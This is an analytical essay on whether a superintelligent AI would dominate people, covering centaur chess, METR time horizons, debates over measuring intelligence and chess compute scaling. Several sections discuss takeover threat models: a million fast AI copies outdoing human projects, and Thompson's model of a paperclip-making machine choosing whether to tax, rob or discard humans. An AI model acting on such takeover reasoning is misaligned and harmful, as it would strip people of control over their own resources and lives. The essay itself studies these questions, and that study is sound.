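The human players prepared openings, told the engine which lines to examine more deeply, and chose between engines that disagreed. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how the runner-up studied the openings that automatic players always chose and prepared difficult lines against them. Human players also used up time and made operating mistakes. Juan Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, thought that missed games and similar accidents affected the standings more than other reports indicated. A human-led team still won the event, as Nickel's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* records.

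People could still improve on engines' play for a few years longer in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), describes beating the reigning Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a twelfth move that engines had overlooked. The move appears to lose a piece in a shallow search, and only a deeper search shows that it wins. Such discoveries became very rare after engines with neural networks arrived. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd final. The 34th final began in December 2024, and Gian-Maria Tani reports in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) that 54% of the games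 have finished, "unfortunately all in draws".

By 2014 the human partner added little to a human-engine team at ninety minutes a game, and by the early 2020s added little at any speed. The engines had become good at the long-range judgement that people used to supply. Software now even chooses between engines, as the economist Tyler Cowen notes in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* disagrees, with low confidence, arguing that people still help by telling the engine which openings to explore. The draws don't rule this out, because a good human idea may not be enough to win if both sides play almost perfectly.

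The result is mixed for Barak and Edelman. A centaur shouldn't lose to an engine as strong as its own, since the human can always play the engine's suggested move. But a human who always does that no longer makes the decisions, and a chief executive who approved every suggestion from an AI adviser would be in much the same position. The executive would also need an adviser that was as good as the opposing machine and was on his side.

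Chess may also tell us little about companies. *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), by avturchin, reports the writer Gwern Branwen's prediction that no human–machine team would stay useful for more than ten years. In the discussion, one reader objected that you can't easily generalise from a game with complete information and limited options. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess while human–machine teams were winning.

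### Training for longer tasks

Barak and Edelman also thought that AI with long-term goals would be hard to train. In *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and reward, a system has to reach a reward before it can learn from it. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The system gets through 100 actions with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It gets through 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, but a company can't undo its past decisions.

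The claim that reinforcement learning had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings was fair in 2022 but is now out of date. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The models also start with a great deal of knowledge from text, so they run into fewer dead ends. If the risk of a dead end at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from about 0.004% to 37%.

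METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than that. Estimates of how long the time horizon has taken to double in recent years range from about three months to a little over four.

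This is much faster progress than you would expect from the 2022 essay's account of reinforcement learning. METR's horizons are still measured in hours, though. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven more doublings, or a little over two years at four months each, if the trend continues that far. And a year-long task isn't necessarily a long-term one in Barak and Edelman's sense. Designing a large bridge can take years, but they count it as a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. METR also needs tasks that it can mark, so the trend could continue for a long time and we still couldn't tell from it whether a machine would be much better than people at a strategy that nobody can mark for a decade.

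The essay's argument about goals has held up less well. Language models like GPT-3 learned to predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In principle, such a model could make its later predictions easier by writing "blah" over and over, because after ten blahs the next one is almost certain. The first few predictions would score badly, but the rest would score well. GPT-3 didn't do this, and Barak and Edelman took that as a sign that short-term training doesn't produce long-term scheming. But a system that is rewarded only at the end of a day's work does learn to accept early losses for later gains. This kind of training extends beyond the next word, though a day is still much shorter than the time a plan to take over the world would need.

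### Which human limits matter

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence. They say people are powerful because of their tools, and AI is one of those tools. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better program doesn't shorten a five-year clinical trial or give itself permission to sell the drug.

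They write that these limits are "(and should be)" external. The words in brackets matter because the people who install an AI system partly decide whether it can move money or run a power station without asking anybody. If they give it those permissions, much of the protection disappears.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds and argues that most tasks aren't like chess. Chess has *computational* limits. People are bad at it because they can't calculate enough moves, so a machine that can will play far better. Writing has *intrinsic* limits, which presumably means that no novel could surpass *Middlemarch* by as much as Stockfish surpasses a club player. Medical research has limits of *knowledge*, because nobody knows what a new drug does to people until some people have taken it, and thinking faster doesn't change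 that.

To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument testable. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have "simple automated tools". They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". An AI would not refute these predictions by forecasting better than one untrained person, or by persuading people to do something that is good for them. The word "meaningfully" also allows for a small AI advantage over trained humans.

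The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution shaped people to survive on the African savanna, not to get the best possible *Brier score*, a measure of forecasting error. He sees no reason to think that humans happen to be near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he has misunderstood them. They claim that trained teams with simple tools, not unaided brains, are close to the *irreducible error*, the error that would remain no matter how good the forecaster was. They add that the best forecasters today do far better than an early human from the savanna would.

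A small calculation shows why this could be true. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the square of the gap between your forecast and what happens, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If an event really has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and averages

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60% has an average error of 0.22. Almost all of that error comes from the unpredictability of the event itself, so a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better.

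But "really has a 70% chance" means 70% given the available evidence. A machine that has read every local newspaper in the country might justifiably say 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data lowers the irreducible error, but they expect people to use that data too. They also think that forecasting doesn't need the heavy computation that makes chess engines unbeatable. They may be right. But if the human team needs a language model to read the newspapers, it is a human-machine team like the centaurs in chess, and we have to ask what the humans add.

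### How much intelligence gets you

Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that intelligence helps people to get power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. She knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually beat an advantage in everything else. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far short of world domination, and Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

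Grace disagrees with the objection that people are too similar in intelligence for us to learn anything by comparing them. By her rough figures, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best chess players from the worst, while an amateur is only 400 to 2,800 points better than a player who moves at random. So the human range can be a large part of the whole range. This weakens the objection, but chess ratings measure years of practice as well as intelligence. Chess is also an awkward example for her, because engines reached the top of the human range in 1997 and then kept improving.

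Grace also asks how much room for improvement, or *headroom*, there is above human performance in the areas that matter. She suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so no genius will make one twice as good. In a contest there is always room to be better than the other side, but the other side can improve too. If brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers, the same people may go to prison as before. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think anyone has shown it.

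Another limit is the amount of thinking a large project takes. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive, working on it. Grace concludes that a machine somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society. This is a good argument against a single machine, but a much weaker one against the million fast copies imagined earlier, which would do 3.6 million years of work in a month, enough for about twelve Manhattan Projects at three years each. Most of the project's workers, however, were building and running factories, which the copies couldn't do by thinking. Grace accepts that enough AI labour probably could take over the world, but says that the quantity is an empirical question that the usual argument leaves out.

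She also compares AI agents, which pursue goals on their own, with people who have the same abilities available as tools. An agent can combine its abilities more smoothly. Someone who can multiply in her head will do it at the supermarket, where getting out a calculator is too much bother, but nobody minds using one before buying a house. So agents may have a large advantage in fast-moving situations and a small one in big, slow decisions. This supports Barak and Edelman's view of the two companies, provided that control of the world depends on the big, slow decisions, which it might not in a cyberattack or a fast war.

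Grace points out that the argument for AI takeover would apply nearly as well to corporations. They have goals that aren't quite ours and can do things that no individual can, yet people mostly keep them under control. One difference is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse, leak or resign. Grace lists this sort of reply and says that, if it is right, the argument about AI should include it. She considers the risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

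### Trade or theft

Suppose all these doubts are mistaken, and a machine becomes far stronger than people and cares nothing for them. The economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that it might still leave them with something. His example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which it can either buy from the people who own it or steal.

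If governments can punish theft and find it worthwhile, the machine buys zinc rather than stealing it. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, it takes only part of the zinc, so that people don't move their mining to a rival's territory. If it has no rivals and people cannot leave, it may still do better by taxing them than by taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to mine more zinc the next year.

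The condition for this is simple. Let *S* be what the machine gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets each year after that, and *T* what it gets each year from a tax. Let *δ* be its patience, the value it puts on a ton of zinc next year compared with a ton today. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the right-hand side is 60/90, or two-thirds, so the machine taxes as long as it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine to be very patient if it can be backed up and so needn't die.

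His last case is a machine that has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the machine pays in advance. It will pay if it values the later delivery enough. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can't punish the machine, that they can't leave, and that the machine is impatient. Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire for this reason. Barak and Edelman, by contrast, recommend building short-term AI that is just as powerful as the long-term kind. They expect it to be safer because a system without long-term goals can't aim to take over the world.

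In Thompson's account, people become worse off as their bargaining position weakens, and he allows that the taxing machine might be a slave-owner who feeds its slaves because they work better. Such a machine would be dominant by any ordinary definition, so his model describes how a dominant machine would treat people. It gives no reason to think that machines won't become dominant.

It also assumes that the machine gets more zinc with people around than without them. Thompson defends this by *comparative advantage*: even if the machine is better at mining than people, it has more valuable things to do, so it should leave the mining to them. But people take up land and energy, and the machine might put robots in the mine instead. Suppose robots would bring in 50 a year once the people were gone, while taxing the people brings in 40. The right-hand side of the condition becomes 60/50, or 1.2.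 Since *δ* is always less than 1, no amount of patience would make the machine keep the people on.

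## The case that superintelligence is not a single measurable thing

Barak and Edelman, Grace, and Thompson all question how much a more intelligent machine could do with its advantage, but they mostly assume that "more intelligent" means something. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, disputes that assumption in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

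### Kelly's squirrel

Kelly objects to a chart in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that puts minds on a line, with small animals at one end, geniuses further along, and room for machines beyond them. He asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel on it. Nobody has a measurement that would settle the order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly thinks every mind is a mix of strong and weak abilities, and that artificial minds will be new kinds of mix.

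He expects machines to beat people at more and more particular things, without any one machine beating them at everything. He cites industrial machinery as a precedent. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift any human, but after two hundred years no single machine is better than an average person at every physical task. The comparison works less well for software, because one computer, unlike a crane or a sewing machine, can do many different jobs by running different programs.

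One of Kelly's complaints is out of date. In 2017 he found no evidence that AI's performance was doubling at regular intervals, and the experts he asked agreed that they had no unit for measuring it. METR's time horizon now provides one, and AI's performance by that measure has doubled every few months, though Kelly could fairly call it one dimension among many.

### No free lunch

Chollet used mathematics to support the objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2017. He wrote that the *no-free-lunch theorems* show there is no such thing as general intelligence. These theorems concern methods of learning from data or searching for the best answer, and David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known of them in the 1990s. They show that no method does better than any other, or better than random guessing, when results are averaged over every possible problem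 with equal weight.

You can see why with a coin. Somebody flips it three times, and you have to guess the third flip from the first two. There are eight possible sequences. One rule, *repeat*, is to guess whatever the second flip was. It is right for HHH, HTT, THH and TTT. The opposite rule, *switch*, is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, both rules are right half the time. No cleverer rule can do better, because heads and tails are equally likely to follow any first two flips.

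Now suppose the coin is rigged so that HHH and TTT each turn up 30% of the time, and the other six sequences share the remaining 40% equally. *Repeat* is now right about 73% of the time and *switch* about 27%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply because the sequences are no longer equally likely.

The usual reply to Chollet is that our world is like the joke-shop coin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) nine days after his essay. That reply points out how strange a world would be if every sequence were equally likely. After a thousand heads in a row, the next flip would be as likely to be tails as heads, and nobody could learn anything from experience. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of equal likelihood absurd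 for any real situation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

MIRI also gives "more general" a clear meaning. Consider a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73%. It is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead puts the chance of heads, after *M* heads and *N* tails, at

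(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of one half before the first flip and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Within a couple of hundred flips it does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it also works on coins with any other bias. A person is more general still. Shown HTTHTTHTTHTT, a person sees the pattern and predicts heads next, while Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of only about one third. No predictor is best on every possible sequence, but some do well on many more of the sequences that occur in practice than others.

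Chollet later accepted that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform draw from all possible tasks. The theorems still support his point that any learner has to assume something about its problems before it can learn from data. Human assumptions suit some problems much better than others. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

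### Trade-offs

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel concedes that the theorems count every possible problem equally, and he doesn't rely on them directly. In *superintelligence is a free lunch* (The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017), he proposes a looser principle that getting better at one thing tends to make you worse at others.

Hoel's main argument is an analogy with evolution. An organism that was fitter in every environment than anything now living there would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any bacterium, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No organism could do all of those things. Hoel thinks that a mind that played perfect Go, bluffed at poker, factored enormous numbers, told funny stories and planned world domination would be impossible in the same way. Even a fairly good generalist would lose each job to a specialist.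 He expects a "tangled bank" (Darwin's phrase) of machine minds, with one program flying planes and another filtering spam.

Some of the trade-offs in biology come from having one body, which can't be both microscopic and the size of an orca. Others come from limited resources, and these should apply to minds too. But they only limit how good a mind can be with a given amount of resources. Suppose that skill at a task is the square root of the computing power a mind devotes to it. A mind with 200 units can score 10 at each of two tasks, or about 14 at one and nothing at the other. A mind with 20,000 units faces the same trade-off but can score 100 at each. Hoel's principle holds for both minds, even though the larger one can be ten times as good at both tasks.

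A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs therefore didn't stop evolution from producing a mind that was better nearly across the board. Hoel's argument requires a limit near human ability, but the principle gives no reason to put it there. He has since added a note that single systems now do well at many tasks and that he expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. In a second essay, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he supposes a machine a hundred times smarter than people at everything people do and argues that it would still fail to conquer the world. That argument is about power, and it assumes that "a hundred times smarter" is a meaningful description.

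### Bodies, cultures and new skills

Chollet's 2017 essay makes a second argument, which doesn't depend on any theorem. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, surroundings, other people and a culture. Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. AI Myths reports that he also thinks a superhuman brain in a human body today would achieve no more than a clever person does. Otherwise, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the world's major problems.

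MIRI answers that people don't have to rely on the reflexes they were born with. People given a console and an octopus-shaped robot would probably learn to operate the robot, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon. Culture may not be essential either. Human Go masters learn by studying other people's games, but AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules, became far better than any of them after three days of playing against itself. This is strong evidence about Go but weaker evidence about law or politics, where the only way to find out how people will react is to try something on them. Machines don't need to reinvent human culture, though, because much of it is in writing and language models have already learned from it.

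In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) compares intelligence with physical fitness. If you tested many people at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, the results would be correlated, and it would be reasonable to talk about general fitness. But the fittest person alive would still die on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human intelligence is general in this limited way, good for far more than evolution selected it for but useless for most conceivable tasks.

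He then proposes a measure. On his definition, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account three things:

- *priors*, which are what the system knows before it starts;
- *experience*, the amount of practice it gets;
- *generalisation difficulty*, how far the test differs from the practice.

Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill because engineers can give a machine skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice data. If two people start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a given standard at an unfamiliar game after ten hours and the other after a thousand, they are equally skilled, but the faster learner is more intelligent. Great skill at chess is good evidence that a human is intelligent, since nobody is born knowing chess, but it is not evidence that a machine built to play chess is intelligent.

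He defines generalisation difficulty with a formula:

difficulty = H(test solution | practice solution) / H(test solution)

*H* is the length of the shortest program that produces something. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The numerator is how many more bits you would need to produce that program if you already had the shortest program that was perfect on the practice problems. If the test program is 1,000 bits long, the difficulty is 0.05 if you need 50 more bits and 0.9 if you need 900.

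Chollet thinks intelligence can be measured once someone has chosen the tasks and decided how much weight to give each. He says this choice is subjective and recommends using tasks that matter to humans. He also sees no reason to assume that humans learn as efficiently as possible. He allows that a machine might learn more efficiently than people do or handle a wider range of tasks, which by his account would make it more intelligent than a human.

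*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Dominance certainly depends on more than efficient learning. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue even though he was surely the more intelligent player by Chollet's measure, since he had to learn chess from experience while engineers built much of Deep Blue's skill into it. Efficient learning would matter more in a conflict that kept producing new situations and left no time to practise.

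### One scale for every machine

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on anybody's choice of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following.

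- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and rewards and chooses actions.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
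- *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Chollet's *H* is the same quantity. It is small for a string of a trillion zeros, which a short program can print, and large for a long random string.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.

*Υ* (the Greek letter upsilon) is therefore an average of the agent's results across all environments, with simple environments counting most. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that you should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A longer formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

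As a simplified example, suppose there are only two environments. A coin-guessing game takes 5 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/32, and chess takes 12 bits (really it would take far more), so its weight is 1/4,096. A chess specialist that earns nothing at the coin game and the full reward at chess scores 1/4,096. A simple learner that earns half the reward at the coin game and nothing at chess scores 1/64, which is 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far and picks the action with the best expected result.

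Because these weights don't treat all problems as equally likely, they also avoid the no-free-lunch theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learning methods do better than others on average if simpler problems are more likely in this way.

Nobody can calculate *Υ*, however. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you must know what every shorter program does. Some of them run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved there is no general way to tell which. Tests can only estimate the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make this approach practical in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Chollet's formula has the same problem, because it also uses the length of the shortest program.

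A worse difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language you write it in, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the choice of *reference machine*. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 5 bits and the coin game 12. The specialist's score then rises to 1/32 and the learner's falls to 1/8,192, which puts the specialist far ahead even though neither has changed. The difference in program length between two languages is limited, because a program of fixed length can translate one into the other, but seven bits was enough to reverse the ranking here. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change like this. They expect the effect to be small for very capable machines and simple reference machines, but say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

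It isn't clear where people would rank on the scale. Hoel thinks Einstein would score badly, because humans are hopeless at most possible problems, like picking out two matching pixels on a television screen. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, which have the largest weights, but say it would take experiments to find out how people would do in the rest.

Others reject the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to every scheme of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they argue that one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible,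 that gives a very different number.

### When the weights don't matter

Sometimes every reasonable way of weighting different skills gives the same answer about who is better. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of these skills, and so is much better at the position overall.

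The table below gives invented scores for people and two machines.

| Ability | People | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 60 | 95 |
| Programming | 45 | 70 | 95 |
| Forecasting | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| Running an organisation | 55 | 60 | 35 |
| Average, all abilities equal | 50 | 62 | 65 |
| Average, last two abilities count four times | 54 | 62 | 50 |

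Machine A beats people in every row, so it stays ahead however you weight the rows. Changing the units in any row makes no difference either, as long as better performance still gets a higher number. We can therefore say that Machine A is more capable than people at these five things without a single scale of intelligence. Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is meaningless doesn't follow from his premise that intelligence has many dimensions.

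One reader of the Princeton post replied that we know what skills a centre fielder needs, but have no agreed list for intelligence. The longer the list, the harder it is for a machine to be best at everything on it. If the list included remembering where acorns are, Machine A might lose to a squirrel. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by counting only "domains of interest", and allows a few exceptions even there. Remembering where acorns are probably wouldn't count for a claim about dominance, since that list should contain whatever helps to decide who gets control.

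Machine B, by contrast, is better than people at some things and worse at others, so whether it is "more intelligent than people" depends entirely on how the abilities are weighted. With equal weights, it scores well above people and also above Machine A. If persuasion and running an organisation count four times as much as the other abilities, it scores below people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep resembling Machine B. They call this *strange intelligence*, a mixture of superhuman ability at some things and poor performance at others, sometimes within the same subject. The definitions don't settle whether machines' abilities tend to rise together, but researchers can measure it.

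If superintelligence is not a single measurable thing, several common inferences fail. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine is good at persuasion, since any evidence linking the two comes from studies of humans. A silly mistake doesn't show that the machine is weak at other tasks, either. Claims that intelligence will grow exponentially also make little sense without a scale to measure it on. This last objection doesn't apply to Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion, which requires only one ability that improves itself.

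One mind can dominate another even if each is better at some tasks. In Kelly's example, squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are, but that hasn't stopped people from cutting down the squirrels' trees. A machine might win a conflict that depended on breaking into computers and lose one that depended on winning elections, and you couldn't tell from its average score which kind of conflict to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power partly because it avoids ranking minds.

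The winning abilities also don't all have to be in one machine. Kelly and Hoel expect many kinds of specialised minds, none of them better than people at everything. Together, those minds might still beat people in every row of the table. MIRI argues that a hundred agents are little different in practice from one if, from outside, they seem to pursue the same goals. That condition is doubtful for programs that different companies build for different customers, but more plausible for a million copies of the same program.

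## How much skill additional computing power buys

Sutton argues that search and learning keep improving with more computation, but he does not say how fast. A company with a big enough budget could leave everyone else far behind if every tenfold increase in computing power made a machine ten times as likely to beat its rivals, but nobody could get very far ahead by buying hardware if a tenfold increase brought only a slight edge.

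### Five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with results in five fields. (The first of them is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the economist with the zinc mine.)

| Field | Measure of success | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
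| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real molecule, out of 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The last column shows how closely differences in results follow differences in computing power.

In all five fields, steady improvement took exponential growth in computing power. The American weather service would need about a thousand times the computing power to cut its three-day forecast error by one more degree Fahrenheit. In chess, if each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height produces eight times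 as many blocks.

Some rows have much weaker evidence behind them than others. The protein figure is based on five programs. Thompson and his colleagues planned to study four oil companies, but only BP's data were good enough to use. With computing power held fixed, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out, so by these figures the company had to more than double its computing power every year to keep its success rate from falling.

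For the two games, the need for exponential growth comes partly from the Elo scale, which measures the ratio between two players' expected scores. A lead of 242 Elo points means a ratio of 10^(242/400), or about four to one. A player with ten times the computing power of an otherwise equal rival can therefore expect about four times the rival's score, which is a decent gain. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same point about programs that learn by playing themselves, where a straight line in Elo points corresponds to a power law in playing strength. This explanation doesn't apply to the weather service, which measures its errors in degrees.

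The shares in the last column probably overstate the contribution of computing power. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, and a statistical fit can't easily separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields run experiments. For example, the weather service can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves before it asks for a bigger computer. Such experiments are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 88% of the improvement in chess.

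### A thousandfold increase in chess

A cleaner test is to keep the chess program the same and change only how much computation it does.

The 242 points per tenfold increase equal 242 × log₁₀(2), or about 73 points, per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page kept by the engine's developers, lists a test between two identical copies of Stockfish. One had eight minutes a game, plus a few seconds per move, and the other had an eighth of that. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 points. Eight times the thinking time is three doublings, so the gain was again about 73 points per doubling.

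At that rate, a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) buys about 730 points. The weaker side's expected score is then

1 / (1 + 10^(730/400)) ≈ 0.015

or one and a half points in a hundred games. That is roughly the gap between Magnus Carlsen and the best engines.

But the rate depends on where you start. When Stockfish began with ten seconds a game, eight times as much thinking was worth about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. At the other end, the gains almost disappear. A chess programmer's forum post, fastgm's *Elo gain by core doubling*, reports matches of 3,000 games in which the engine Komodo 14 played itself with twice as many processor threads (streams of computation running side by side) as its opponent:

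| Threads | Gain in Elo points | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 78 | 68% |
| 4 against 2 | 74 | 69% |
| 8 against 4 | 59 | 73% |
| 16 against 8 | 43 | 78% |
| 32 against 16 | 25 | 81% |
| 64 against 32 | 33 | 81% |
| 128 against 64 | 4 | 84% |

Komodo gained a total of 316 points from 128 times the threads. If every doubling had added as much as the first, the total would have been 546. Some of the shortfall comes from threads duplicating one another's work, since eight threads gave Stockfish only about 82% of the gain from eight times the thinking time. Even so, three more doublings, which would have brought Komodo to a thousandfold increase, would probably have added little.

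### New programs on old machines

The strength of a modern engine on an old computer shows how much of the progress in chess came from better programming. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment which found that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 home computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 specialised chess chips to reach that level in 1997. In a forum thread, *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, one contributor puts Stockfish 11 at 2,900 to 2,950 points on an early Pentium, higher than any human has ever been rated. These are estimates from slowed-down engines, not results of matches on old machines, and a 486 usually had too little memory for a modern engine.

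The reverse experiment is to run an old program on a new machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes an overnight match between Stockfish and the old engine Rebel 6, running on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. The rating formula gives an infinite difference for a clean sweep, but Rebel would probably have drawn at least once if the gap were much less than 1,000 points.

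A more precise comparison measures how much extra time an older program needs to match a newer one. Stockfish's developers tested this with version 14, from July 2021, and version 17, from September 2024. Version 14 needed about six times as much thinking time to match version 17 in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as much in one-minute games. Three years of better programming therefore improved play as much as a six- to sixteenfold increase in computing power, or 1.8- to 2.4-fold a year. Ratings from the Computer Chess Index (2026) are consistent with this. Stockfish 18 scores 3,553 points at the shortest of three time limits, which is higher than the 3,393 points Stockfish 10, from 2018, scores at the longest.

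A better chess program can make up for a large disadvantage in hardware, but finding that program may itself require computing power. The largest jump between versions in those tests, about 170 points, came with Stockfish 12, which was the first to judge positions with a neural network. Training such a network takes a lot of computation.

### When nearly every game is a draw

The draws in the Komodo table explain much of the shrinking gains. Two perfect players would presumably draw every game from the normal starting position, although nobody has proved it. As both sides approach perfect play, the weaker one makes fewer mistakes that lose a game. An engine that won 2% of its games against a rival and drew the rest would score 51%, which the formula converts to a lead of only 7 points.

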